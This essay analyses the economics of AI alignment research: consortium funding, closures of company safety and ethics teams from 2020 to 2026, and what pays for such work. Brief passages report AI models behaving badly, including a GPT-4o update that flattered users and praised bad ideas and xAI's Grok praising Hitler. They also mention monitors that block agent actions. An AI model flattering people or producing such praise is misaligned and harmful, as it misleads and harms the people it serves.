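Alignment research suits a consortium very well in one respect, since the backlash from one company's accident could hurt them all. Electricity companies faced the same danger after Three Mile Island, and they set up a nuclear safety centre at EPRI and a separate organisation to inspect one another's plants. Long-horizon research also has large spillovers, so by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's reasoning, companies should do more of it when they cooperate than when they work separately.

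But the same shared danger makes free riding harder to stop. SEMATECH at first made equipment makers wait a year before selling non-members what they had developed with its help, which gave companies a reason to join. If an alignment consortium kept its safety methods from non-members, they would be more likely to have an accident, and members would share the consequences.

Two other problems are specific to AI. Some experiments need access to the inner workings of a company's newest model, which the company will not want to show to competitors. If a member found an alignment method that also improved its products, it would be tempted to keep the method to itself, and its rivals would suspect it of doing so.

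A consortium could avoid much of this by working on theory, shared tests and models that anyone can download. Companies would still have to check whether the results held for their own secret models.

### Would it replace in-house teams?

A shared team could replace part of each company's own team. Suppose six companies each employ a team like the example one, at $200 million a year. If they shared one such team instead, each would pay about $33 million. Each would also need people who could apply the results, perhaps the 24 specialists from the earlier estimate, at $48 million. The total of $81 million is about 60% less than the cost of a full team, so a company without excess profits would find it much easier to afford.

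The number of researchers would fall from 600 to 244. Some of the lost work would be duplication, as Irwin and Klenow concluded about SEMATECH. But when nobody knows what will work, six teams are more likely than one to try different approaches, and they can check one another's findings.

The joint team would also depend on the company teams for experienced staff, problems worth studying and tests on the latest models. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* describes a model in which shared and private research strengthen each other, with shared research making up between 20% and 80% of the total. If companies closed their own teams because the joint team existed, they would lose much of the benefit they were paying for.

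A consortium could still protect some long-term research from one company's bad year. SEMATECH's members had to give two years' notice before leaving. Under the same rule, a company leaving the joint team would owe another $67 million, and the other members would have two years to replace its share.

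## What happened when companies broke up their AI safety and ethics teams?

SEMATECH's members had to give notice before leaving, but a company can break up its own research team immediately. Between 2020 and 2026, Google, Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI closed or reorganised seven teams that worked on AI safety or ethics. The Financial Times reported an eighth closure, which OpenAI denies.

The first four teams worked on AI ethics, which mostly meant harms that products were already causing, such as software that worked less well for people with darker skin. OpenAI's teams worked on dangers from more capable models, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's teams are therefore a closer guide to what might happen to alignment research.

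| Team | Size | Task | Company's reason | Where people and work went | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI (2020–21) | 10 in June 2021 | Study AI's effects on society | Disputes with its two leaders; a wish to put such work under one head | A larger responsible AI division; some staff left for an outside institute | *R*, *H* |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics (2022) | At least 6 | Make Twitter's algorithms fairer and more transparent | Heavy losses | Staff laid off | *R*, *U* |
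| Microsoft, Ethics and Society (2023) | About 30 in 2020, 7 by late 2022 | Apply the company's AI principles to products | Company-wide cuts | Most staff moved to other teams, the rest laid off; a policy office remained | *U*, *R* |
| Meta, Responsible AI (2023) | Unclear | Reduce harm from Meta's AI systems | Moving staff closer to products | Mostly the generative AI product group | *R*, *U* |
| OpenAI, Superalignment (May 2024) | Unclear | Learn to control AI much smarter than people | Spreading the work across its research | Other research teams; one leader went to Anthropic | *O*, *H* |
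| OpenAI, AGI Readiness (October 2024) | Unclear | Prepare the company and society for AGI | Its leader was leaving | Other teams | *O*, *R* |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment (early 2026) | 7 | Promote the company's mission | Routine reorganisation | Other teams | *H*, *R* |
| OpenAI, Preparedness (July 2026, disputed) | Unclear | Assess and contain catastrophic risks | Streamlining | Senior staff in existing teams | *U*, *R* |

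The companies did not use the decision rule to explain the teams, so the last column is an inference from what each team did.

After a company breaks up a team, other people may carry on the team's work. A team can also survive but lose its freedom.

### Google's Ethical AI team

Google's case began with a paper that criticised large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reports that executives told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the Ethical AI team, to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She left in December 2020. Gebru said Google had fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google dismissed the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, and told VentureBeat that she had violated its code of conduct multiple times.

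Google kept the team but placed it in a larger division under Marian Croak, an engineering executive. In May 2021 Croak announced that the division would double to 200 researchers. She said that failing to behave ethically "severely damages the brand" of a company, according to Kanebridge News' *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*. This is the reputation motive, but the dispute had already damaged Google's reputation among researchers. An outside academic quoted in BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* said Google had sabotaged its own efforts to become a credible research centre. Samy Bengio, a research manager whom the team saw as an ally, resigned in April. By June the ten remaining members had been through months of uncertainty, according to a Recode article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2021).

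A year after Croak's announcement, Google would not give figures for the division's growth. Croak said investment was increasing, but Alex Hanna, who had left the team for a research institute founded by Gebru, said the promised doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Hanna also told Tech Brew (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, 2022) that the approval process for papers was arduous and that whether a paper was approved could depend on who reviewed it.

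The division also had no power over products. Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, said that other groups could refuse an ethics review and would agree to one only if they expected it to improve their product. He named YouTube and Google's search-safety team as exceptions, because they heard from customers when something went wrong. So Google's ethics researchers had influence where their work had a clear use (*U*). Google still employed many people working on responsible AI, but its researchers had less reason to believe they could publish criticism of its products.

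### Cuts at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half of its staff a week later, including the whole machine-learning ethics team. According to The Quint, he wrote that he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. The ethics team could have accounted for only a small part of those losses. If it had 20 people costing $500,000 each, it cost $10 million a year, or about two and a half days of losses. A new owner who needs to save money quickly may cut any team he thinks the company can run without, even if it costs little.

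The team had expected this, and former members told Wired that they had hurried to publish their research before Musk took over, according to Business Insider. One said they wanted to "stick a flag in the ground and say it exists". Publishing gave outsiders permanent access to findings that a new owner might have withheld. The team had also run a public contest to find bias in one of Twitter's algorithms, as Gizmodo notes, so outsiders knew how to look for such problems.

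Microsoft earned more than $70 billion in the financial year when it closed its Ethics and Society team. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the closure was part of a round of 10,000 layoffs. A reorganisation in October 2022 had already cut the team from about 30 people to seven. Mackie (2023), in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, attributes the decision largely to pressure from senior executives to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

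Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, but cut its Ethics and Society team, which included some of the people who turned those rules into decisions about products. A former employee quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs* said that product staff often could not see how the rules applied to their work, and that the team's job "was to show them".

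Companies may have been cutting research in general rather than singling out ethics. VentureBeat points out that when Meta laid off 11,000 people in November 2022, it also closed Probability, a 50-person research team that worked on subjects such as chip design and making AI more efficient. That work could have saved Meta money, so a commercial use did not guarantee a team's survival either.

A year later, The Information reported that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to the group that built generative AI products. Meta said this would bring the staff closer to product development and that it would keep investing in responsible AI. Meta made $39 billion in profit that year.

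### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The company gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. No such AI existed, so this was long-horizon alignment research.

OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The promise didn't cover computing power secured later, so the team's share would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by that date and later had a million, the team's 20,000 chips would be 2% of the total.

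The team apparently received much less computing than OpenAI had promised. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never came close to the promised amount and repeatedly turned down requests for more chips. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get the computing they needed. The promise was specific, but it had no yearly schedule, and outsiders could not check how much computing the team used, so they might not notice if OpenAI fell behind.

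Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI, but Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Within days OpenAI dissolved the team, about ten months into its planned four years. The company said it was integrating the work more closely with the rest of its research.

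The research continued. Leike joined Anthropic that month to lead a team working on many of the same problems. OpenAI also continued its alignment research, and later employed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the 2025 joint paper on keeping models' reasoning readable. Still, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety had left by August. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. This is one former employee's view, but the next departure from OpenAI supported part of it.

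### From AGI Readiness to Preparedness

Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024 after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reports that he complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research. He also thought people would take his warnings more seriously once he left, because they often dismiss such warnings from industry as hype. This is a problem for the reputation motive, since a company may fund research on the dangers of AI to look responsible, and the public may then discount the research because the company funded it.

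OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and spread the others around the company. Brundage arranged to pass some of his projects to Mission Alignment, a team OpenAI had created a month earlier to promote its aim of making AGI benefit everyone. But in early 2026 OpenAI disbanded that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left OpenAI by August.

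In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that all the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader.

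In August, a dispute followed over the Preparedness team, which OpenAI had set up in 2023 to work out whether its models could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that strong leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

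In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams take responsibility for separate kinds of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether this still amounts to a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to the narrower job of studying AI that improves itself.

OpenAI still performed the Preparedness team's function in at least one case. In early August, it slowed the release of its next model because the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached a level the company called critical. Preparedness existed to inform this sort of decision. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and if the new arrangement was only days old, the tests and thresholds were probably the old team's work, so the next few decisions will be better evidence of whether the function survived.

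OpenAI described the changes as streamlining. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. It also closed Sora, its video app, so safety staff were not the only people affected.

### Three dismissals in October

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

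OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called their conduct a breach of trust but did not publish details.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the three employees' own accounts of their firing. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni thought the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term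 interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to The Information concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its latest model.

These accounts may be partly compatible. OpenAI may have found real breaches of its rules, and the rules may forbid things that safety researchers need to do. People who work with outside evaluators share sensitive information more often than their colleagues, so they have more chances to break a confidentiality rule. An employer that wanted to remove a critic could easily use such a breach as an excuse.

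Earlier disputes fit both explanations. Google accused Mitchell of sharing internal documents with outsiders, and in 2024 OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking (Fortune, 2024). In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed its plans for erotica on ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, not of sharing information, and she called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO.

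The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI did not end that work. METR was among the outside evaluators that the company agreed to embed in November. The researchers also feared that colleagues would be afraid to raise concerns, which is much harder to check. Losing three people barely changes the size of a safety organisation, but it could affect what the remaining staff are willing to tell an evaluator.

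### Should safety researchers sit with product teams?

Companies often defend these reorganisations by arguing that safety staff do more good alongside the people who build the product. Google made this case in April 2024, when it moved its Responsible AI researchers to Google DeepMind. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai wrote that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled" and that responsibility would be clearer at each stage. A few months earlier, Google had split up its Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles. About 90% of that team moved to the trust and safety group, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

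Some evidence supports the argument. Lemoine's account shows how easily product groups could ignore a separate division. By contrast, when Google was developing a way to detect abnormal heart rhythms with a phone camera, its ethics staff helped discover that the results were less reliable for people with darker skin, and Google had to deal with this before release. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, thinks getting a company to carry out safety work is harder than deciding what work to do, according to a summary of his interview with Wiblin.

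The case against placing safety staff in product groups is that people find it hard to give independent advice to a manager whose launch they might delay. Suppose a delay would cost a product group $30 million in sales. Launching on time would lose the company an expected $100 million, but only $10 million of that would appear in the group's own results. The company should wait, but the head of the group would rather launch. Safety staff who report to that person will be under pressure to agree, while those who report to someone else are freer to recommend a delay.

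Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different kinds of work. Product alignment work benefits from being close to the product. Decisions to hold back a model and research that may produce unwelcome results need people who do not depend on the launch. A company can employ both kinds of people, as banks do when they put risk managers in each trading business and a separate risk department above them. The danger is that a company moves everyone into product groups and presents this as an improvement.

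Working with product teams did not protect jobs on Twitter's ethics team either. According to TechPoint, the team had moved out of a separate research group to work alongside product teams two years before Musk closed the team.

### Teams that lasted

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team has survived while other Google teams have closed. It grew by 39% in 2023 and 37% in the first part of 2024. But its work has changed. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team used to avoid working on problems with current Gemini models, because this work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now chooses projects that should also apply to later systems, and works closely with the Gemini teams to put the results into the product.

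Their reasons are scientific. They think today's models resemble the ones that will soon speed up AI research, so progress on today's models should carry over. The team also moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders, a favourite technique for finding concepts inside a model, after mostly negative results in practical uses. But a company that wanted more *U* from its alignment team would have pushed it in the same direction, and outsiders cannot easily separate the scientific reasons from company pressure.

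The team still does long-term research. Some members study debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can find the truth, and others work on a general theory of agents. The team has also advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. Its work on severe risks from Google's models has spread to many other teams at the company.

Anthropic has kept dedicated alignment researchers since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. It lost money for most of that time, so high profits cannot explain why it kept them. A better explanation is that its managers wanted the research and its investors were willing to wait for profits. But those investors expected very large profits, so Anthropic's record does not show whether it would keep the researchers if it could promise only a normal return.

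### Which work came back?

Companies mostly kept the work that helped them release products, such as testing models, training them to refuse dangerous requests and writing safety rules. Microsoft, for example, reported that its responsible AI staff grew from 350 to more than 400 in the second half of 2023, months after it closed its Ethics and Society team. The growth received far less attention than the closure. Twitter is the clearest exception to this pattern.

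Long-horizon research also continued, but less securely. The ideas behind Superalignment survived partly because Leike took them to a competitor that wanted them. Moving to a competitor protects the research only while some company is hiring. If every AI company came under financial pressure at once, researchers who lost their jobs might have to go to universities and non-profits, which have much less computing power.

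Of the work these teams did, independent criticism was the least likely to return to the same company. Hanna and Brundage left for organisations where they could speak more freely, and Brundage later founded a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Outsiders can study published models and company policies, but they cannot see an unreleased model or attend the meeting where the company decides whether to release it. The new embedded assessors may restore some independent criticism inside companies, though the companies set the terms.

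Eight cases are too few to establish a precise rule, and four come from OpenAI, where the same few executives were in charge, so they are not independent. Technology companies also reorganise often. If safety and ethics teams normally lasted four years, having just over five teams at a time would produce eight closures in six years. OpenAI's record looks worse than that. Superalignment lasted about 10 months, Mission Alignment about 16, and Preparedness about 33, if it did close. That is an average of less than two years, which makes long-term research hard to do.

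Google, Microsoft and Meta broke up teams while earning tens of billions of dollars a year, so spare profits do not protect a team that managers no longer want. A company without spare profits may still treat its teams worse. Twitter was the only one of the five that cited losses, and it dismissed the researchers instead of reassigning them.

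## What do alignment teams cost, and what would still pay for them?

AI companies publish very little about what they spend on alignment. The best recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D computing between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*).

That share can be converted into a rough dollar amount. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Much of that pays for serving customers. If half of it went to R&D, that 6% share would be $1.2 billion a year, 12 times what the example team spends on computing. If only a quarter did, it would be $600 million.

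One week may not be typical, since a large training run would lower safety's share while it lasted. Safety work can also include blocking requests for help with weapons, so long-horizon alignment research probably gets much less than 6%. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model. Safety's share of researchers could therefore be larger than its share of computing.

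The figures for the other two companies are older or vaguer:

| Company | Alignment or safety staff | Computing | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No published number, out of more than 5,000 employees | About 6% of AI R&D computing in one week of July 2026 | Customers and investors |
| OpenAI | About 30 people on AGI safety in 2024, half of whom had left by August, according to Daniel Kokotajlo | A 2023 promise of 20% of the computing it then had, which it reportedly did not keep | Customers and investors |
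| Google DeepMind | Its main alignment team grew by 39% in 2023 and 37% in part of 2024 | No comparable figure | Mostly Google's advertising profits |

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it wants outside evaluators to monitor figures like its 6%, which would make cuts harder to hide.

### Who pays now

Google is the only one of the three that clearly pays for alignment research out of spare profits. Its parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. At that rate, it earns the example team's yearly budget in about 18 hours.

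Anthropic's accounts are harder to read. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times the figure a year earlier, but that the company recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion. Of that loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The charge was so large because Anthropic's shares had become so valuable. If a company borrows $1 billion on such notes, and the shares the lenders could claim then rise in value to $5 billion, the company has to record a $4 billion loss, although it has paid nobody.

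Mowshowitz seems too generous in calling Anthropic profitable. He bases this on its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the same six months, but cash flow leaves out real costs such as the shares a company gives its employees. Without the charge, Anthropic still lost $8.3 billion. In the third quarter it had an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11%. Four such quarters would bring in $7.4 billion, while a 10% return on the $141 billion it has raised would be $14 billion. So Anthropic does not yet earn a normal return, let alone excess profits. It can pay for alignment research because its investors expect very large profits later.

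OpenAI was in a similar position in the first half of 2025, the latest period for which figures have come out. The Information reported that the company's revenue was about $4.3 billion, less than it spent on R&D alone.

### What alignment research has done for products

The best example of alignment research that paid is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It grew out of 2017 work by OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT from GPT-3, a language model that often ignored what users asked for.

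OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model was trained to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the first model to give answers that the second would score highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later in 2022.

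Few alignment results are likely to be worth as much. The method also had a weakness that later embarrassed OpenAI. In April 2025 the company gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Managers had released it partly because users in trials liked it, although some expert testers had felt something was off.

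A model's bad behaviour can also lose its developer a sale, at least for a while. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. The agency that handles much of the US government's purchasing then dropped plans to offer Grok to other agencies, Wired reported. But the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI within a week of the incident, and the purchasing agency made its own deal in September.

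Delays are probably more expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns, according to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026). If a new model would add $1 billion a month in sales, and the company again keeps 40 cents of each dollar, each month of delay costs $400 million, twice the example team's yearly budget.

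OpenAI's response was expensive too. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused some frontier training, while Anthropic saw no need to. If a company has to monitor $5 billion of computing a year, a 20% overhead costs it $1 billion. A method that did the same job for 16% would save $200 million, enough to pay for the whole example team. But the saving would justify funding the team only if the team found the method, and other engineers would be looking for it too.

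### How soon each kind of work pays

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's precautions into three stages. During research it contains models in isolated environments. When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour. After release, it guards against misuse and misalignment among customers. A company can use an alignment result sooner if it helps at one of these stages now:

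| Work | What the company uses it for | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| Training for intended behaviour | Making the next model more useful and reliable | Weeks or months |
| Testing | Deciding whether staff or customers can use a model | Until the next release |
| Monitoring AI agents | Stopping harmful actions as they happen | Little or none |
| Interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model | Finding the cause of a fault or checking for hidden aims | Months for some methods, while others never prove useful |
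| Oversight of models more capable than their supervisors | Checking work that people cannot judge for themselves | Usually years |

The waits are rough judgements and can change quickly. Monitoring, for example, was mostly research about future systems a few years ago. In August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents on its own systems and found that its live monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them, or at least 20,000, as 凤凰网 reports. A second system checks actions afterwards and marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, of which staff look at about 50. A company that hands so much work to agents needs better ways to choose which transcripts staff read.

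### Adding up the example team's gains

The earlier estimates for hiring, tax and options can now go into one sum. The *gap* is what the company's products or reputation would still have to bring in each year:

*gap = C − (H + S + O)*

The cost *C* is $200 million. Three adjustments prevent double counting. If researchers accept lower pay, the company spends less on research, so its tax credit shrinks slightly. Knowledge of outside research helps make a company ready to act, so the option's value already includes the value of learning. If alignment one day limits sales, the option's value also includes the sales that a ready company wins, so those sales are not counted again as product value or reputation.

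The earlier option estimate was for a single payment some years away, so it has to be converted to a yearly figure. If a company has a 10% chance of a $10 billion gain in four years, and rivals take half of that gain, its expected gain is $500 million. A company that set aside $108 million a year at a 10% return would have $500 million after four years, so the option is worth $108 million a year.

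| Assumptions | Hiring | Tax | Option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 25 researchers would take 14% less pay in order to publish; no usable tax credit; a 5% chance of the gain, half of it kept, after five years | $3.5 million | 0 | $41 million | $156 million |
| Middle: 65 would take 25% less; full credit; a 10% chance, half kept, after four years | $16 million | $13 million | $108 million | $63 million |
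| Middle, but the option is worth nothing | $16 million | $13 million | 0 | $171 million |
| Hopeful: all 100 would take 25% less; full credit; a 10% chance, all kept, after three years | $25 million | $12 million | $302 million | None ($139 million to spare) |

The result depends on the option, because the other two gains together always total less than a fifth of the cost. The option is also the least certain number in the table, since nobody knows whether the chance of the $10 billion gain is 10% or 1%.

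If the company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it would need about $160 million in extra sales to fill the middle gap, or $430 million if the option is worthless. Those amounts are 0.2% and 0.6% of sales for a company with Anthropic's revenue of about $67 billion a year, and 3% and nearly 9% for a company with $5 billion.

The total also combines two groups with very different returns. The 24 specialists who could follow outside research would cost $48 million. If they provide half of the option's value, as assumed earlier, they bring in $61 million in the middle case, which more than covers their cost. The other 76 cost $152 million and bring in $76 million. To break even, each of them would have to add another $1 million a year, half of what they cost, through products or reputation.

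A company could close that gap by moving some of the 76 to product alignment work, but then fewer people would be working on the problems that gave the option its value.

### A price war with open models

Companies such as DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download and run. If these became good enough for most customers, many suppliers could sell access to the same model, and prices would fall towards the cost of computing. Most of those suppliers would do no alignment research of their own.

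Suppose a company then kept 10 cents of each extra dollar of sales instead of 40, and the possible $10 billion gain shrank proportionally to $2.5 billion. The option would be worth $27 million a year. In the middle case, the gap would grow from $63 million to $144 million, and the company would need $1.4 billion of extra sales to close it. Even the 24 specialists would bring in only about $20 million, less than their $48 million cost.

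Salaries would probably fall along with expected profits. If pay halved, the gap would be about $105 million, still larger than before the price war.

The company might avoid some of this if customers would pay extra for a model whose supplier takes responsibility for it. A customer who runs a downloaded model may have no supplier to call when it misbehaves. Charging 1% more on $15 billion of sales would bring in another $150 million at no extra cost, enough to fill the gap. But product alignment work could provide most of what those customers would be paying for.

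### A fall in investment

If nervous investors wanted a return of 20% a year instead of 10%, the value of the option in the middle case would fall only from $108 million to $93 million a year. A company making losses might also be unable to use its tax credit for years, and the gap would then be about $91 million. In this calculation, the damage is smaller than in the price war.

Cash would be the bigger problem. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, enough to pay the example team for 655 years. But it had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. Its cash and the $81 billion from its share sale would together cover only about a quarter of that. The rest has to come from future customers or investors, and the commitments equal about 12 years of sales at its late-2026 rate of revenue. A company that can't get out of its computing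 contracts will look for savings in what it can cut quickly, including staff.

Long contracts could also help the alignment team. If demand fell, the company might have chips it had already paid for and could not use or rent out. Computing for alignment would then cost almost nothing extra, so the team would cost little more than its pay, which is about $84 million a year with the discount for publishing. That is less than the option alone is worth.

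Outside shareholders could not easily force a cut at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the board, and according to Anthropic's prospectus, a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But that protection lasts only while the company has money. Google DeepMind would be safer if investors avoided AI companies, because its parent could keep funding it from advertising profits.

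### Stricter law

A law could cover the gap if it required results that testers cannot already provide. Suppose a government had to approve each new model and, as in the example of the delayed release, getting approval a month earlier was worth $400 million to the company. In the middle case, the team would cover its $63 million gap by shortening the wait by about five days a year.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a law that would require AI companies to move computing away from making models more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In one of the paper's illustrations, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%. Serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and other research, which includes safety, rises from 4% to 11%. For a company that spends $40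 billion a year on computing, the increase in other research would be worth $2.8 billion a year.

The proposal is meant to slow AI down. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The cap would also change what a company gives up when it lends chips to alignment researchers. Today it gives up more capable models, but under a cap it would give up only what the chips could earn from customers. Its rivals would face the same rule, so it would not fall behind by obeying.

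The auditor, like a tax authority subsidising alignment research, would have to decide which work deserves that label, with billions of dollars at stake. Even a perfect auditor could not make a company spend its permitted research time on long-horizon problems.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Companies can also create demand for alignment research by committing themselves to safety requirements. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in February 2026.

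The promise had made some safety research commercially urgent. If a missing safeguard would stop a release, inventing it was worth as much as the release. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, and that it could put that level of safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

It gave three reasons for the change. Tests had been too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements, such as security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model. Those are reasonable objections to the old policy, but competition mattered too. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral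 commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps some demand for alignment researchers. It requires the company to publish a roadmap with goals for alignment and other areas, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic calls the goals public targets, not hard commitments. A separate appendix covers commitments related to competitors, and TIME reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

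Suppose that, under the old rule, the lack of an alignment method would have delayed a model by three months, at a cost of $400 million a month. By finding the method in time, the example team would have saved the company $1.2 billion. If the company can release the model without the method and describe the remaining risk in a report, finding the method may save it nothing.

The question may come up soon. A July 2026 version of the policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, to about twice its pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

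### Alignment research by AI agents

The other factor in this calculation is that AI can now do some of the team's work for very little money. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and shared the score before trying again.

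The best methods reduced all ten faults and beat the untrained model every time on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help.

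An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 per fault, not counting the chips that trained the models. At $1 million a year, a researcher on the example team costs about $500 an hour.

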